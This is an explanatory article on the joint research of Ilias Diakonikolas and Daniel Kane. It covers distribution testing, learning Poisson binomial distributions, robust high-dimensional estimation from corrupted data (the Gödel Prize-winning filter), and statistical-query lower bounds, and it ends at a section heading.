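# The collaboration of Ilias Diakonikolas and Daniel Kane in algorithmic statistics

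## From a first paper in 2010 to the testing of distributions

Ilias Diakonikolas and Daniel Kane are theoretical computer scientists who have written about a hundred papers and a textbook together. Their common subject is algorithmic statistics, the study of how much data and computing a statistical task requires. A thousand data points may be enough to answer a question even when no known method can find the answer in a reasonable time. Much of their joint work concerns data that are partly wrong, and one of their papers on this subject, written with four other researchers, won the 2026 Gödel Prize, a yearly award in theoretical computer science. Their collaboration began with a problem about random bits, and their first sustained run of papers dealt with checking a hypothesis about a distribution from as few samples as possible.

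### The two researchers

Diakonikolas is the Sheldon B. Lubar Professor of Computer Sciences at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (Badger Talks, *Ilias Diakonikolas*). He was at Columbia University from 2004 to 2010, then at Berkeley, Edinburgh and the University of Southern California, and moved to Wisconsin in 2019 (dblp, *Ilias Diakonikolas*). His early work concerned threshold functions, which give a yes-or-no answer by comparing a weighted sum or a polynomial with a cut-off. He then turned to learning "structured" distributions, those whose general shape is known in advance. With Siu-On Chan, Rocco Servedio and Xiaorui Sun, for instance, he found a general method for learning distributions whose curves can be approximated well by a few polynomial pieces. He received the 2024 Grace Murray Hopper Award, which the Association for Computing Machinery gives to young researchers (Robey 2025,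 *Ilias Diakonikolas wins ACM Grace Hopper Award for breakthrough techniques*).

Kane is a professor of mathematics and computer science at the University of California, San Diego, where he arrived in 2014 after three years as a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford. The earliest papers in his *CV*, from 2004, are on number theory. In high school he took courses at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, with the number theorist Ken Ono as his research advisor. He earned two bachelor's degrees at MIT in 2007 and a doctorate in mathematics at Harvard in 2011. The UC San Diego page that lists his papers gives the title of his thesis as *On Elliptic Curves, the ABC Conjecture, and Polynomial Threshold Functions*. Diakonikolas shared his interest in polynomial threshold functions.

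### Samples, distance and running time

A sample is an independent draw from an unknown distribution. If a shop sells a million products, for example, each sale is one draw, and the distribution gives each product's chance of being the next one sold. The sample complexity of a task is the number of draws it needs, even with unlimited computing. Running time is measured separately. Theorists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.

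The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time are at distance 0.1. The testing papers mostly use the ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences over all outcomes, which is twice the total variation distance. Below, ε is the distance that a method must be able to detect. The formulas here omit constant factors, so the factor of two does not affect them.

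The straightforward way to learn a distribution on n outcomes is to record how often each one occurs, which takes about n/ε² samples. For the shop, with n = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1, that is 100 million sales.

### Random bits and quadratic threshold functions

Diakonikolas and Kane wrote their first joint paper, *Bounded Independence Fools Degree-2 Threshold Functions* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Nelson, 2009), with Jelani Nelson, then at MIT, and the three presented it at the Symposium on Foundations of Computer Science (FOCS) in 2010. It is about how much less random a function's inputs can be without changing its average output much, and does not involve unknown distributions. A degree-2 threshold function takes n inputs, each +1 or −1, evaluates a quadratic polynomial in them and outputs only the sign. Its true average output is the average when the inputs are n independent fair coin flips.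 A k-wise independent distribution needs less randomness because only groups of up to k inputs must behave like independent fair coins, while larger groups may be correlated. Such a distribution "fools" the function if it shifts the average output by at most ε.

The theorem is that k of about 1/ε⁹ suffices for every degree-2 threshold function, regardless of n. Diakonikolas and others had settled degree 1 the year before, with k of about 1/ε². For degree 2, nobody had known whether any k growing more slowly than n would suffice.

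The proof uses the fact that a polynomial of degree at most k has the same average under k-wise independent inputs as under fully independent ones, because each of its terms involves at most k inputs. The sign function has a jump, so it is not a polynomial. The three researchers therefore smoothed the jump with a tool from Fourier analysis and approximated the smooth version by a low-degree polynomial. Smoothing in one variable had worked for degree 1 but fails for quadratics, so they split the quadratic into three better-behaved parts and smoothed a region in three dimensions.

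A short random seed, here about log n/ε⁹ bits instead of n, is enough to generate k-wise independent inputs. This saves bits only when n is enormous, because 1/ε⁹ is already a billion at ε = 0.1. Around the same time, Raghu Meka and David Zuckerman independently built generators for polynomials of every degree, but theirs are designed specifically for the purpose and do not rely on k-wise independence alone.

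Kane's list then shows no joint paper for more than four years.

### Testing distributions of a simple shape

When the collaboration resumed, Diakonikolas was at Edinburgh, and Kane visited him there. They worked on distribution testing, the problem of deciding from samples whether an unknown distribution has some property or is far from every distribution that has it. A tester must answer correctly with probability at least 2/3 in both cases. Repeating the test and taking the majority answer can make the probability of error arbitrarily small. If the distribution is close to having the property but does not have it, either answer is acceptable.

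Testing a distribution takes fewer samples than learning it. Suppose the question is whether all n products sell equally often. If only half of them sell at all, repeats will turn up more often than they should. Repeats start to appear after about √n draws, as in the birthday paradox, and the full bound is √n/ε² samples. Liam Paninski had proved that bound for the uniform distribution in 2008, and Gregory and Paul Valiant had extended it to any known distribution in 2014.

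For very large n, even √n samples is a lot. In *Testing Identity of Structured Distributions* (2014), Diakonikolas, Kane and Vladimir Nikishkin, a student at Edinburgh, reduced the number for distributions on an ordered range, such as prices or ages, when something is known about their shape. The number of samples needed depends on how often the curves of the two distributions cross. If they cross about k times, cutting the range at the crossings leaves about k intervals, and comparing the probabilities of whole intervals captures the entire difference. The number of samples falls to √k/ε², which no longer depends on n. Because the locations of the crossings are unknown, the algorithm cuts the range in several different ways, chosen before drawing any samples and based only on the known distribution. It then runs a simple test on each version. If the distributions differ, at least one of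 these tests detects it.

Within a year, Diakonikolas, Kane and Nikishkin (2015) addressed the case of two unknown distributions in *Optimal Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Testing Closeness of Structured Distributions*. They could no longer prepare the cuts in advance, and finding good ones from data would take about as many samples as learning the distributions. Their test instead draws samples from both distributions, sorts them all along the line, and counts how often neighbours come from the same source. If the two distributions agree, a neighbour is as likely to come from one as from the other, so an excess of neighbours from the same source indicates that the distributions differ.

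This takes the larger of k^(4/5)/ε^(6/5) and √k/ε² samples, and no method can do better. The first term comes from the hardest examples, in which the two distributions differ in about k tiny patterns. Each pattern has a piece of one distribution between two pieces of the other and has probability about ε/k. The order of two samples in a pattern gives no information, so detecting the difference takes three. With m samples, about m³ε³/k² patterns contain three, and this number must exceed the random fluctuations of about √m in the count of neighbours. Setting the two equal gives m = k^(4/5)/ε^(6/5).

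That argument covers only testers whose answer depends on the order of the samples. To cover all testers, the proof uses Ramsey theory, the branch of combinatorics that finds regular patterns inside any large enough structure. Any tester's domain contains a large subset on which only the order matters, and the hard examples fit into that subset. As a result, nobody can write down the hard distributions explicitly.

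### One recipe for many tests

By 2015 researchers had a separate statistic for nearly every testing problem, often with a long analysis. In *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions*, Diakonikolas and Kane (2016) replaced most of these with a single statistic that requires no assumption about the distribution's shape.

Diakonikolas and Kane start from a familiar test for whether two distributions are the same. Samples are drawn from both, and each outcome is counted, appearing X times in one sample and Y times in the other. The test computes (X − Y)² − (X + Y) for each outcome, where X + Y is what chance alone contributes to the square on average. The total over all outcomes stays near zero if the distributions are the same and otherwise grows with the sum of the squared differences between their probabilities.

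The test needs about b·n/ε² samples, where b is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities for the flatter of the two distributions. If that distribution is uniform, b is 1/√n and the test needs about √n/ε² samples, which is the best possible. But heavy outcomes make the test inefficient. If one outcome has half the probability in both distributions, b is at least 1/2, and testing takes as many samples as learning the distributions.

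Tuğkan Batu and colleagues had dealt with this in 2000 by learning the heavy outcomes separately and testing only the light ones. Diakonikolas and three coauthors later showed that this approach inevitably uses more samples than necessary when both distributions are unknown, and they suggested that squared differences might be the wrong tool. The 2016 paper instead keeps the squared differences and removes the learning step.

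The algorithm splits heavy outcomes into several bins. If outcome i is split into a bins, the algorithm puts each sample of i into one of them at random. This requires no extra samples. It also leaves the ℓ1 distance between the distributions unchanged, because the difference at i is divided equally among the bins. But the contribution of i to the sum of squares shrinks by a factor of a.

When one distribution is known, its probabilities determine how many bins each outcome is split into. With n = 1,000,000, an outcome of probability 0.01 is split into 10,001 bins, each with a probability just under one millionth. Splitting at most doubles the number of bins and leaves none of them heavy, so the squared-difference test then needs √n/ε² samples, or 100,000 for ε = 0.1.

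When both distributions are unknown, the algorithm has to find the heavy outcomes from samples. It draws k samples from one of the distributions and adds a bin to an outcome each time it appears. Heavy outcomes appear often and so get many bins. The sum of squares then falls to 1/k or less on average, so the test itself needs n/(√k·ε²) samples. A larger k reduces that number but means drawing more samples in the preparation. The two stages use equal numbers of samples at k = n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), which in the example is about 215,000 each. For very small ε, below about 0.03 here, the term √n/ε² dominates.

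The table compares these figures with those for distributions of a simple shape, histograms with 10,000 flat steps. All the figures omit constant factors, so only their orders of magnitude are meaningful.

| Task, with ε = 0.1 | Any distribution on 1,000,000 outcomes | Histogram with 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Test against a known distribution | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Compare two unknown distributions | 215,000 | 25,000 |
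| Learn the distribution | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The two main bounds for arbitrary distributions were already known in 2016, but the new proof of them fits in a paragraph. Applying the same method to other problems gave new results. One problem was testing whether two quantities are independent, where even the two-dimensional case had been open. If the quantities take n and m values, with n the larger number, the number of samples needed grows as the larger of √(nm)/ε² and n^(2/3)m^(1/3)/ε^(4/3). Another was comparing two distributions using many samples from one and few from the other.

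Diakonikolas and Kane also gave a new way to prove that no tester can succeed with fewer samples. In their method, a hidden coin flip decides whether the samples come from a distribution with the property or from one far from it. If the mutual information between the samples and the coin flip is close to zero, no tester can succeed. Earlier proofs worked only for properties that do not depend on how the outcomes are labeled, so they did not cover independence, for example.

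Other researchers soon adopted the recipe. Oded Goldreich explained it in his textbook on property testing and refined it to show that testing against any known distribution reduces to testing uniformity. Ten years after the paper appeared, *Entropy Equivalence Testing* (2026) cites it on six pages.

### Sums of independent variables

While working on the testing papers, Diakonikolas and Kane began to collaborate with Alistair Stewart, then a researcher at Edinburgh who later moved with Diakonikolas to Southern California. In 2016 they published three papers together on learning distributions of sums of random variables. Suppose a million people each decide independently whether to buy a ticket, each with a different probability. The total number of buyers follows a Poisson binomial distribution, which is easy to learn even though it has a million unknown parameters.

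*Optimal Learning via the Fourier Transform* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2015) gives the clearest explanation. The Fourier transform represents a distribution as a mixture of waves, with one number for the strength of each frequency. For a sum of independent variables, the transform is the product of the transforms of the parts. Each factor has size at most 1, and strictly less than 1 away from a few special frequencies, so the product of many such factors is close to zero except near those frequencies.

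The algorithm uses this fact. It first takes a few samples to estimate the mean and variance roughly, and these determine where the strong frequencies can lie. It then uses a larger batch to estimate the transform at those frequencies, and sets it to zero everywhere else. The saving comes from setting these values to zero, since estimating them would only add noise. Inverting the transform gives the distribution.

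If each variable takes k possible values, about k/ε² samples suffice, up to logarithmic factors, however many variables are summed. The best earlier method for general k needed at least k⁹/ε⁶. For the ticket buyers, k is 2, but their total may spread over a few thousand values, so learning it value by value would take thousands of times 1/ε² samples. Diakonikolas and colleagues also found the exact rate, (k/ε²)·√log(1/ε), which is slightly more than it takes to learn a single variable.

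This method returns a list of wave strengths, not the buying probabilities themselves. *Learning Poisson Binomial Distributions* (2011), by Diakonikolas, Constantinos Daskalakis and Rocco Servedio, gave an algorithm that produces those probabilities in time (1/ε)^O(log²(1/ε)). In *Properly Learning Poisson Binomial Distributions in Almost Polynomial Time* (2015), Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart cut the exponent to about log log(1/ε), which grows so slowly that it is nearly constant. They proved that about log(1/ε) distinct probabilities are enough to approximate any such distribution, which left far fewer unknowns to solve for.

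In the third paper, each person chooses among several options instead of two. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2015), in *The Fourier Transform of Poisson Multinomial Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications*, gave the first efficient algorithm for learning the distribution of the resulting counts. None had existed even for three options. They used the same analysis to speed up the search for approximate equilibria in games where a player's payoff depends only on how many others pick each strategy. They also used it to remove the number of variables from the error bound of a central limit theorem, which Gregory and Paul Valiant had conjectured was possible.

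### Testing since 2016

They continued to work on testing alongside robust estimation, which they also began in 2016. Their joint papers covered Bayesian networks in 2017, conditional independence in 2018, and testers with very small error probability in 2021. Two more recent papers return to questions from the early period.

Sorting samples and comparing neighbours works on a line, but points in a plane have no natural order. Diakonikolas, Kane and Liu (2023), in *Testing Closeness of Multivariate Distributions via Ramsey Theory*, presented at the 2024 Symposium on Theory of Computing, replaced the k intervals with k separate rectangles whose sides run parallel to the axes. They found the first test for two unknown distributions that, in any fixed dimension, needs fewer samples than learning them. The number grows like k^(6/7), against k^(4/5) on the line, and a nearly matching lower bound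 shows that the higher exponent is unavoidable in higher dimensions. Ramsey theory, used in 2015 only to prove the lower bound, is now part of the algorithm too. The practical gain is less certain, because the bound also carries a factor of (log k)^d in d dimensions. For k = 10,000 in the plane, that factor is about 85, while k is less than four times k^(6/7).

The other paper concerns distributions for which a tester may give either answer. Two laboratories that run the same test on such a distribution with fresh data can reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake. A replicable tester must give the same answer in both runs with probability at least 1 − ρ, whatever the distribution, provided the runs use the same internal random choices. *Replicable Uniformity Testing* (2024) had achieved this for uniformity, but it proved its number of samples nearly optimal only within a restricted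 class of algorithms. There are also general methods for converting private algorithms into replicable ones, but they require many more samples. In *Replicable Distribution Testing*, Diakonikolas, Gao, Kane and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic study of the question. They constructed replicable testers for closeness and independence, and for uniformity and closeness they proved nearly optimal lower bounds that hold against every tester.

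## Estimating from corrupted data, from 2016

The methods described so far assume that every sample comes from the unknown distribution. Real data often break this assumption because instruments fail, people mislabel records, and attackers can open fake accounts to feed false examples to a spam filter. In 2016 Diakonikolas and Kane, with four colleagues, asked how accurately a fast algorithm can estimate a distribution when part of the data is wrong in unpredictable ways. They presented their answer at FOCS that year, and the journal version is Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*.

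The other authors were Gautam Kamath, Jerry Li, Ankur Moitra and Stewart. According to notes on the title page, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart did part of the work at Edinburgh. Moitra was at MIT, where Kamath and Li were graduate students. Both students did part of the work as interns at Microsoft Research Cambridge.

### The adversary

The six researchers modelled bad data as ε-corruption, in which an adversary inspects all the samples, removes a fraction ε of them and replaces them with any points it likes. The algorithm receives the altered set without knowing which points are false. From here on, ε stands for the corrupted fraction rather than the distance it denoted in the testing papers.

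In the classical model, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964, the adversary can only add bad points and must choose them without seeing the good ones. Under ε-corruption, the adversary can also delete good points, for example the largest ones, so those that remain are no longer a fair sample. A guarantee against such an adversary also covers accidental errors, as well as data with no false points if the true distribution is within total variation distance ε of the assumed one.

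### Why the usual estimates fail

The simplest task is to estimate a mean. Each data point consists of d measurements, so it is a point in d dimensions. The uncorrupted points come from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with an unknown mean and variance 1 in every direction. Its covariance matrix, the table that gives the variance in every direction, is therefore the identity matrix.

A single corrupted point can ruin the sample mean. If the adversary moves one point out of 1,000 by a million units, the mean moves by 1,000. In one dimension, the median has an error of about ε, and no method can do better. Taking the median of each of the d measurements separately works poorly in high dimensions, because an error of ε in every coordinate adds up to a distance of ε√d. With 1% corruption and 10,000 dimensions, the estimate can be off by one standard deviation.

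Throwing out distant points does not help much either. In high dimensions, nearly all points drawn from a Gaussian lie at about the same distance, √d, from its mean. The adversary can put its own points at that distance too, but all on one side, so that they shift the sample mean by about ε√d without being unusually far away.

John Tukey proposed a better median in 1975. The depth of a point is the smallest share of the data that lies on one side of any flat boundary through it, and the Tukey median is the deepest point. Its error is about ε in any number of dimensions, which is the best possible. But computing it is NP-hard, and the known algorithms take time exponential in the dimension d. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues wrote in *Robustness Meets Algorithms* (2021) that they knew of no one who had computed it for a data set of even moderate size in more than six dimensions.

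Every method before 2016 had either a running time that grew exponentially with the dimension or an error that grew polynomially with it, as Kamath (2024) explains in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*. Huber had complained in 1997 that the robust methods available at the time seemed unusable on a table of 2,000 rows and 50 columns.

### The filter

If the adversary controls 1% of the points and wants to shift the mean by 0.5, its points must lie, on average, 50 units away in the direction of the shift, because 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. Variance depends on squared distance, so these points add about 0.01 × 50² = 25 to a variance that should be 1.

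In 2,500 dimensions, a distance of 50 from the mean is normal, since every honest point is about that far away. But the honest points are spread over all directions, and along any single direction nearly all of them lie within 3 or 4 units of the mean. A test of variance in the right direction will therefore detect the adversary's points even when a test of distance misses them.

In general, to shift the mean by s, the corrupted points must lie about s/ε away, which adds about s²/ε to the variance. So if they add at most λ to the variance in every direction, they shift the mean by at most about √(ελ).

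The algorithm cannot require λ to be zero, because the adversary also deletes uncorrupted points. Deleting the most extreme fraction ε on one side of a Gaussian changes the variance by about ε·log(1/ε) and the mean by about ε√log(1/ε). The algorithm therefore has to tolerate a deviation of about ε·log(1/ε) in the variance. Putting this value for λ into the rule gives a total error of order ε√log(1/ε), which does not depend on d. For 1% corruption, this is about 0.02, up to a constant factor.

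The filter is the algorithm that Diakonikolas and colleagues built on this idea:

1. Discard any points that are absurdly far from the rest.
2. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the remaining points, and find the direction in which the variance is furthest from 1.
3. If it differs from 1 by no more than about ε·log(1/ε), output the mean and stop.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the mean along that direction. Find a distance beyond which there are several times as many points as a Gaussian would allow, remove those points and return to step 2.

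Such a distance always exists, because the variance could not be so large if the data thinned out as quickly as a Gaussian. In the example, a Gaussian has about one point in 16,000 more than 4 units from its mean, while the corrupted data have at least one in 100. Removing the points beyond 10 units eliminates all the false points and almost none of the genuine ones.

A more careful adversary spreads out the corrupted points, so the filter needs several rounds and also removes some uncorrupted ones. Each round removes more corrupted points than uncorrupted ones, so the process must end. The proof bounds the number of rounds by d, up to logarithmic factors. Each round takes little computation because it needs only a rough approximation to the direction of largest variance.

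The filter's error is larger than the Tukey median's by a factor of √log(1/ε). Kamath notes evidence that no fast algorithm can avoid this factor.

### Unknown covariance and a second method

If the covariance is also unknown, there is no known value to compare the variance with. The algorithm instead checks the averages of fourth powers. Corruption that distorts the covariance shows up in these averages, and for a Gaussian the covariance determines what they should be.

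The full algorithm first subtracts the points in pairs, which cancels the mean. It estimates the covariance from these differences, rescales the data so that the variance is close to 1 in every direction, and then estimates the mean as before. The resulting Gaussian is within total variation distance of order ε·log^(3/2)(1/ε) of the true one. The six researchers also treated lists of independent yes-or-no variables and some mixtures of simple distributions, with larger errors.

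Their second method, convex programming, keeps all the points and gives each a weight. No weight may be much larger than 1/N, where N is the number of points, so the algorithm cannot rely on only a few points. It looks for weights that bring the variance around the true mean close to 1 in every direction. The acceptable weightings form a convex set, meaning any average of two acceptable weightings is also acceptable, so standard optimization methods can search it.

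The true mean is unknown, but the algorithm can use the weighted mean instead. When the weighted mean is far from the true mean, the excess variance is so large that the substitution makes little difference. In the original analysis, this method needed fewer samples than the filter, but it relied on the ellipsoid method, which is too slow for large data sets.

### The concurrent paper

At the same conference, Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), three researchers at Georgia Tech, presented an independent solution in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*. They also looked at variance, but they did not rely on the single direction where it is largest, because the adversary can make that direction misleading. A few distant points placed symmetrically on both sides of the mean inflate the variance without shifting the mean.

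Their algorithm first removes distant points, which limits the total variance the adversary can add. It then divides the space into two halves, one containing the directions of largest variance and the other those of smallest variance. In the low-variance half, the corrupted points can shift the mean only a little, so the sample mean is accurate there. The algorithm repeats the procedure on the high-variance half until one dimension is left, where it uses the median. The halving takes about log d rounds, and the total error is of order ε√log d.

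The table compares the methods for 1% corruption in 10,000 dimensions, omitting constant factors.

| Method | Order of error | Value in the example | Fast to compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | unlimited | unlimited | yes |
| Median of each coordinate | ε√d | 1 | yes |
| Tukey median | ε | 0.01 | no |
| Lai and colleagues | ε√log d | 0.03 | yes |
| Filter | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.02 | yes |

For this task, the two 2016 papers are much closer to each other than to any earlier work. When d is smaller than 1/ε, the bound of Lai and colleagues is the smaller one. Their method also works for a wider range of distributions, because it needs only a limit on the fourth moments. Under that condition, its error is of order ε^(3/4)·√log d, which is close to the best possible for that class when the variance is the same in every direction.

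The filter's advantage is clearer for a Gaussian with unknown covariance. Its error in the mean is then nearly proportional to ε, while the rival method's error scales as √ε·√log d. The filter also guarantees that the estimated distribution is close to the true one in total variation distance, which the rival method's bounds do not imply.

### Tests on data

When the same six researchers programmed the 2016 algorithm in a straightforward way, it often removed no outliers because its thresholds were too cautious. In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, first presented in 2017, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) adjusted the thresholds automatically until the filter removed roughly a fraction ε of the data. They also proved that the filter needs only about d/ε² samples for the mean and d²/ε² for the covariance, up to logarithmic factors, which is close to the minimum.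 For distributions assumed only to have bounded variance, they obtained an error of order √ε, which is the best possible.

Their tests on artificial data used 10% corruption and 100 to 400 dimensions, with 400,000 samples at 400 dimensions. The errors of the sample mean, the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to the data) and two other standard methods grew with the dimension. The filter was almost as accurate as the mean of the uncorrupted points, and the method of Lai and colleagues came second. The gap between these two methods was far wider for covariance, tested with 5% corruption and up to 100 dimensions. The filter's error exceeded that of the estimate from uncorrupted data by about 0.0001 in the higher dimensions, while the error of Lai and colleagues' method exceeded it by between 0.1 and 2.

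They also used genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. In a well-known 2008 study, John Novembre and colleagues had plotted such data along the two directions of largest variance, and the result resembled a map of Europe. Diakonikolas and colleagues took a 20-dimensional version and added false points, which made up 10% of the total. The plot no longer resembled a map, and discarding distant points did not restore the resemblance. The filter mostly restored it, and the method of Lai and colleagues gave a similar but more skewed map.

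This test is weaker evidence than the artificial ones, since the only measure of success was how much the picture looked like Europe. Because the filter looks for unusual points, it also cannot distinguish a small minority from errors. It removed real people along with the false points, especially people from Eastern Europe and from Turkey, which had only four people in the data.

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) extended the approach from estimating means to training models, with Jacob Steinhardt, then at Stanford, in place of Moitra. Most training methods adjust a model's parameters to reduce its errors on the data. Each data point's gradient gives the direction and strength of its pull on the parameters. Corrupted points can do serious damage only if they pull hard in a common direction, a pattern the filter detects. The method therefore trains the model as usual, applies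 the filter to the gradients, removes the suspicious points and trains again.

The researchers tested Sever on predicting how strongly chemical compounds act on proteins, using 3,084 training examples with 410 measurements each. They designed outliers to push the model towards always predicting zero. With 10% outliers, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other methods and 1.23 on clean data. When the researchers tuned the attack against the other methods, most of these methods did worse than removing nothing, because they mainly threw out good data.

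The other test trained a spam filter on 4,137 Enron emails. With 1% of the data poisoned, the filter misclassified 7.34% of the test emails under the worst attack when trained with Sever, and 13.43% to 20.48% when trained with the other methods. The error without poisoning was 3%.

At 3% poisoning, Sever's error rose to 13.53%. In 6 of 48 attacks, the model at first classified some of the false emails correctly, so they had no gradient and the filter could not detect them. These emails began to do damage only after the filter had removed others. A third round of filtering reduced the error to at most 7.4% in all six cases, but the researchers added it after studying the failures, and a user would not know in advance how many rounds to run. The researchers also used the known fraction of outliers to decide how many points to remove, and a user would have to guess that fraction.

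### When most of the data are bad

All these methods need most of the data to be uncorrupted. If the uncorrupted fraction α is below one half, no algorithm can reliably give a single correct answer. With α = 1/5, for example, the adversary can make four more clusters just like the real one, and no algorithm can tell from the data which is real. In list-decodable estimation, the algorithm instead returns a short list of about 1/α candidates, at least one of which is close to the true mean.

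In 2017, Moses Charikar, Steinhardt and Gregory Valiant gave the first efficient algorithm for this problem in high dimensions. Its error was about 1/√α, which is 10 units if 1% of the data are uncorrupted. *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (2017), which Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart presented at the 2018 Symposium on Theory of Computing, greatly reduced this error for Gaussian data.

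The filter cannot do better using variance alone, because a cluster with 1% of the data, 10 units from the rest, adds only 0.01 × 10² = 1 to the variance, no more than the normal spread of a single Gaussian. The cluster is easy to detect with fourth powers, since it adds 0.01 × 10⁴ = 100 to an average that would be 3 for a Gaussian.

The new algorithm therefore looks for polynomials of degree k that behave differently on the whole data set than they would on a Gaussian. It uses them to remove outliers until it has about 1/α subsets, one of which is clean enough to give a good estimate. The error falls to about α^(−1/(2k)), ignoring logarithmic factors and constants that depend on k. In the example, that is 3.2 for k = 2 and 2.2 for k = 3. No algorithm can achieve an error below order √log(1/α), which is 2.1 here. The number of samples needed and the running time, however, grow like d raised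 to a power proportional to k.

The result also helps to separate a mixture of several Gaussians. If a data set combines m equally large groups, any one group can be treated as the honest fraction 1/m and the rest as corruption. The list therefore has a candidate near the centre of every group, and each data point can be assigned to the nearest candidate. Since 2002 the best fast algorithm, by Vempala and Grant Wang, had required the centres to be about m^(1/4) apart. The new algorithm works at a distance of m^c for any fixed c above zero, but takes longer as c gets smaller. Other researchers obtained similar results for mixtures at the same time.

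### The 2026 Gödel Prize

In June 2026 the original paper won its six authors the Gödel Prize, which comes with $5,000. By then other publications had cited it more than 670 times, according to the University of Waterloo's *Gautam Kamath and collaborators awarded 2026 Gödel Prize* (2026).

The citation, in EATCS's *The 2026 Gödel Prize* (2026), credits them with settling whether an algorithm can learn a high-dimensional distribution efficiently from corrupted data without losing accuracy as the dimension grows. By contrast, the error in Lai and colleagues' result still grows slowly with d. The citation also highlights the principle behind the filter, that corruption large enough to distort the mean must produce abnormally large variance in some direction. It credits the paper with helping to launch "modern algorithmic high-dimensional robust statistics" as a field.

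## Proving that some problems are hard, from 2016

For a Gaussian with an unknown mean, the filter's error exceeds the best possible error by a factor of √log(1/ε). In the year they presented the filter, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart found a way to prove that a broad class of fast algorithms cannot remove this factor. They and others have since applied the method to many other problems.

These problems have an information-computation gap, meaning that few samples are enough to solve them in principle, but no known fast algorithm succeeds with so few. Wein (2025) gives a simple example in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*. In a network of n people, each pair is acquainted with probability 1/2, except for a hidden group of k people who all know each other. Exhaustive search can find the group once k exceeds 2·log₂ n, which is about 40 for a million people. The fast algorithms Wein describes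 need k to be about √n, which is 1,000 in the same network.

Such a gap is hard to prove. NP-hardness, the usual evidence that a problem is difficult, shows only that some inputs are hard, and the random data in statistical problems may not be among them. Theorists therefore often prove a weaker statement, that every algorithm of some restricted kind fails.

### Statistical queries

Michael Kearns introduced one such restricted kind, the statistical query (SQ) algorithm, in the 1990s. It can only choose a function with values between −1 and 1 and query the function's average over the unknown distribution, without access to individual data points. The answer can be any number within a tolerance τ of the true average, including the least helpful one. Answering such a query from real data takes about 1/τ² samples, so the tolerance represents the amount of data, and the number of queries represents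 the running time.

The filter fits this model, as do most common methods, including computing means and covariances, finding the direction of largest variance, comparing higher moments, and local search, which improves a guess step by step.

The SQ model does not cover methods that rely on the exact values of individual points. The standard example is learning a parity, where each data point is a string of bits and its label tells whether the number of ones in a hidden set of positions is even or odd. If all labels are correct, each point gives one linear equation, and Gaussian elimination quickly solves the system. An SQ algorithm makes almost no progress, because a wrong guess at the set predicts exactly half the labels correctly, however close the guess is.

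### Hiding a direction

*Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2017; first posted in 2016) uses a method based on non-Gaussian component analysis. In this problem, d-dimensional data follow some distribution A along one hidden direction v and a standard Gaussian in every perpendicular direction. The task is to find v, or just to tell such data from data that are Gaussian in every direction. About d samples are usually enough in principle, because one can test a fine grid of directions, but the grid grows exponentially with d.

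The first step is to choose A so that its first m moments (the averages of x, x² and so on up to x^m) equal those of a standard Gaussian. If the third moment were different, an algorithm could average all d³ products of three coordinates and work out v. When the first m moments match, the averages of products of up to m coordinates don't depend on v, so the algorithm has to use products of m + 1 coordinates, and there are about d^(m+1) of those.

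Another natural strategy is to look at the data along random directions until one looks non-Gaussian. The data along a direction at angle θ to v follow a blurred copy of A. The three researchers measured how far this copy is from a Gaussian by the chi-squared divergence, χ² = ∫(A − G)²/G, where G is the Gaussian density. They proved that blurring multiplies this divergence by at most (cos θ)^(2(m+1)). In 1,000 dimensions, the cosine for a random direction is typically about 0.03, so for m = 3 this bound is about 10⁻¹².

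In the proof, A is written as a Gaussian multiplied by a sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard family with one polynomial of each degree. Because the moments match, the terms of degree 1 to m vanish. Blurring multiplies the term of degree i by (cos θ)^i, so the higher-degree terms shrink to at most (cos θ)^(m+1) times their original size. Squaring gives the factor above.

The second step uses the fact that at most d directions in d-dimensional space can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular is exponential in a power of d. A could be hidden in any of these nearly perpendicular directions. The same calculation shows that the distributions for two such directions are almost uncorrelated, so a query that detects A in one direction is nearly useless for the others. For most of the directions, the answer for fully Gaussian data lies within the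 tolerance, so each query rules out only a tiny share of them.

An SQ algorithm therefore needs either exponentially many queries or a very small tolerance, about √χ²·d^(−(m+1)/4), where χ² is the divergence of A itself. Reaching that tolerance with real data takes about d^((m+1)/2)/χ² samples. Both formulas omit a small loss in the exponent.

### An example with two Gaussians

Let A be an equal mixture of two Gaussians centred at a and −a, each with variance 1 − a². Its mean and third moment are 0 by symmetry, and its variance is a² + (1 − a²) = 1. The first three moments therefore match. The fourth is

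a⁴ + 6a²(1 − a²) + 3(1 − a²)² = 3 − 2a⁴,

compared with 3 for a standard Gaussian.

For a = 0.9, the two humps are about four of their own standard deviations apart, so a plot along v would clearly show both. The fourth moment in that direction is 1.69. At an angle θ to v, the fourth moment is 3 − 2a⁴(cos θ)⁴. For a typical direction in 1,000 dimensions, this differs from 3 by about one part in a million, and detecting such a small difference by averaging would take trillions of samples.

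With m = 3, the theorem implies that any SQ algorithm needs about d² samples, or a million here, unless it makes exponentially many queries. About a thousand are enough in principle. An algorithm that uses d² samples could still be fast, so the strongest results come from distributions that match more moments.

### Mixtures and the filter's error

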